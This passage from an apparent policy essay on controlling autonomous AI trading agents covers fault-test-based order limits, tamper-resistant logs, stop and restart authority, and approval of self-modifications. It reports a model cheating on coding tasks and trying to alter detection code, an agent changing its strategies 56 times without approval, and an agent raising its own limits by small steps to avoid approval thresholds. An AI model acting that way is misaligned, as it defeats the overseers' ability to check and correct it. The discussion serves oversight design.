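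The firm has to measure t, which staff can do during shadow running by planting faults, such as a frozen price or a repeated order, without warning the people on duty. Suppose ten such tests take 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 35 minutes from the first bad order to the stop. The average is 12 minutes, which would allow $20,833 of orders a minute. But at that rate the slowest case would cost $14,583, almost three times the maximum. Using the longest time gives a limit of $7,143 a minute.

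Even the longest test may underestimate how long a real fault would last, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to recognise. AEMO needed 65 minutes to detect and end a fault that had pushed prices to the legal cap, and some less obvious faults in other markets lasted for years. A second limit on total orders reduces the losses from faults that nobody notices. If the agent has to stop after $250,000 of orders until staff have checked its trades, a fault that loses 2 percent can cost only $5,000 between checks, however long it goes unnoticed. The disadvantage is that the agent will also have to stop when it is working properly, perhaps several times a day.

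The loss rate is also uncertain. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, 20 minutes of unwanted trading at $50,000 a minute would cost $70,000. Because stopping the agent does not close its positions, the firm also needs a limit on positions and someone ready to close them.

### What records should the firm keep?

Someone investigating a fault needs to reconstruct what the agent knew, what it tried to do and what actually happened.

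| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its time of arrival | Did the agent receive wrong, old or planted information? |
| Model version and training history | Did the model change before the fault? |
| Instructions, limits and memory at each decision | What was the agent supposed to do, and what could it do? |
| Orders sent, and orders that a limit blocked | What did the agent try to do? |
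| Confirmations from the broker or exchange | What does the firm actually own? |
| Approvals, overrides and stops, with names | Who intervened, and when? |

EU rules cover part of this list. The European Commission's standard requires firms to record what each important software change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Firms must also compare their own trading records with those of brokers and exchanges, in real time where the data allow. High-frequency traders must keep detailed order records for five years. The record of each trading decision identifies the algorithm responsible but has no field for the information the algorithm used.

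For self-learning systems, the AFM recommends recording at least model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions. The objective is the quantity the model is trained to maximise, such as profit after trading costs. A small change to it can alter the system's behaviour more than a new version of the surrounding software. The AFM also warns against using a language model's account of its trading as evidence unless people can trace each statement to the original data.

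The agent should be able to add to these records but not change or delete them. The AFM cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and tried to alter the code meant to detect the cheating. Keeping the log on a separate system, with a copy for the risk team, makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the records. The copy also lets the risk team look for faults without asking the traders for data.

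Blocked orders can reveal a problem before it causes a loss. ESMA expects firms to count how often their limits take effect. If an agent normally reaches a limit once a week and then reaches it 30 times in one morning, staff should investigate even though the limit blocked every bad order.

### Who may stop the agent, and who approves its changes?

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on duty who monitors the agent should be able to stop it without first proving there is a fault, and the agent may also stop itself. A restart should require the trader in charge and someone from the risk team to agree on what went wrong, and the agent should never be able to restart itself.

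RTS 6 requires an independent risk team that can challenge the trader. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders. Compliance staff must have access to the control that cancels orders or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The broker's own kill switch is a backup.

Changes that the agent makes to itself are harder to fit into the existing rules. RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise any substantial update, and its change record includes the person who made the change. AllPath changed its own strategies 56 times in about five weeks without approval. Requiring a person to approve every such change would remove much of the benefit of a learning agent and might lead to careless approvals.

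One solution is to sort the changes by their possible effect. The agent could reduce its own limits freely and adjust its rules within a range that the risk team has approved. A person would have to approve any change to its objective, its permissions or the markets it trades in, and any increase in its limits beyond the approved range.

Staff should measure that range from the last version a person approved. Suppose the agent raises its largest permitted position by 2 percent every night. Each change looks minor, but the limit doubles in 35 nights. A rule that requires approval for any single increase above 10 percent would never be triggered. If staff measure the 10 percent from the last approved version, the agent needs approval on the fifth night.

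### Does AI trading need its own rules?

Existing trading rules are largely technology-neutral, applying to a program's behaviour regardless of how it works. This makes sense because a mistaken $1 million order does the same harm whether it comes from a person, a fixed formula or a language model. Regulators also do not have to decide which programs count as AI, a question that firms could exploit by relabelling their software. Special rules for AI would not have covered Knight's router, which used no AI.

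Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl take the opposing view in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They argue that existing safeguards have become obsolete because autonomous systems can manipulate markets or collude without human intent. They propose rules that cover a system from design to use and become stricter as risk increases.

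Calling the controls on orders "obsolete" seems too strong. Price limits, position limits and kill switches work regardless of anyone's intentions, and the EU already requires them. The Nordic flash crash happened more than four years after RTS 6 took effect, and ESMA's later review found that firms applied order limits inconsistently and not always robustly. Better enforcement would address this weakness more directly than a new law on AI.

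Azzutti and colleagues make a stronger case about systems that keep learning. A test before release provides less assurance if the system changes every night, and a rule against deliberate manipulation is harder to apply if nobody intended the result. The AFM suggests that regulators may need to reinterpret the EU's market abuse rules to cover attempts to mislead trading models with false data. ESMA's briefing gives helpful advice on retraining, but it is not binding.

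A good compromise would be to keep the general rules and add binding duties for systems with certain features. A system that changes its own behaviour after release would need limits on those changes and continued testing during use. A firm whose system depends on an outside model would need notice of changes to that model and a fallback that works without it. These duties would cover a conventional program that adjusts its own settings, but would not apply to a firm that uses a fixed AI model only to forecast trading volumes.

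Regulators have little experience with autonomous agents in real trading, so they could easily get detailed requirements wrong. That is a reason to start with duties that would be useful in almost any case, such as a named sponsor, reliable records and a tested way to stop the system. More demanding rules on how firms design or train their models can wait for evidence from live trading, as long as early limits are low enough to keep losses from the first failures manageable.
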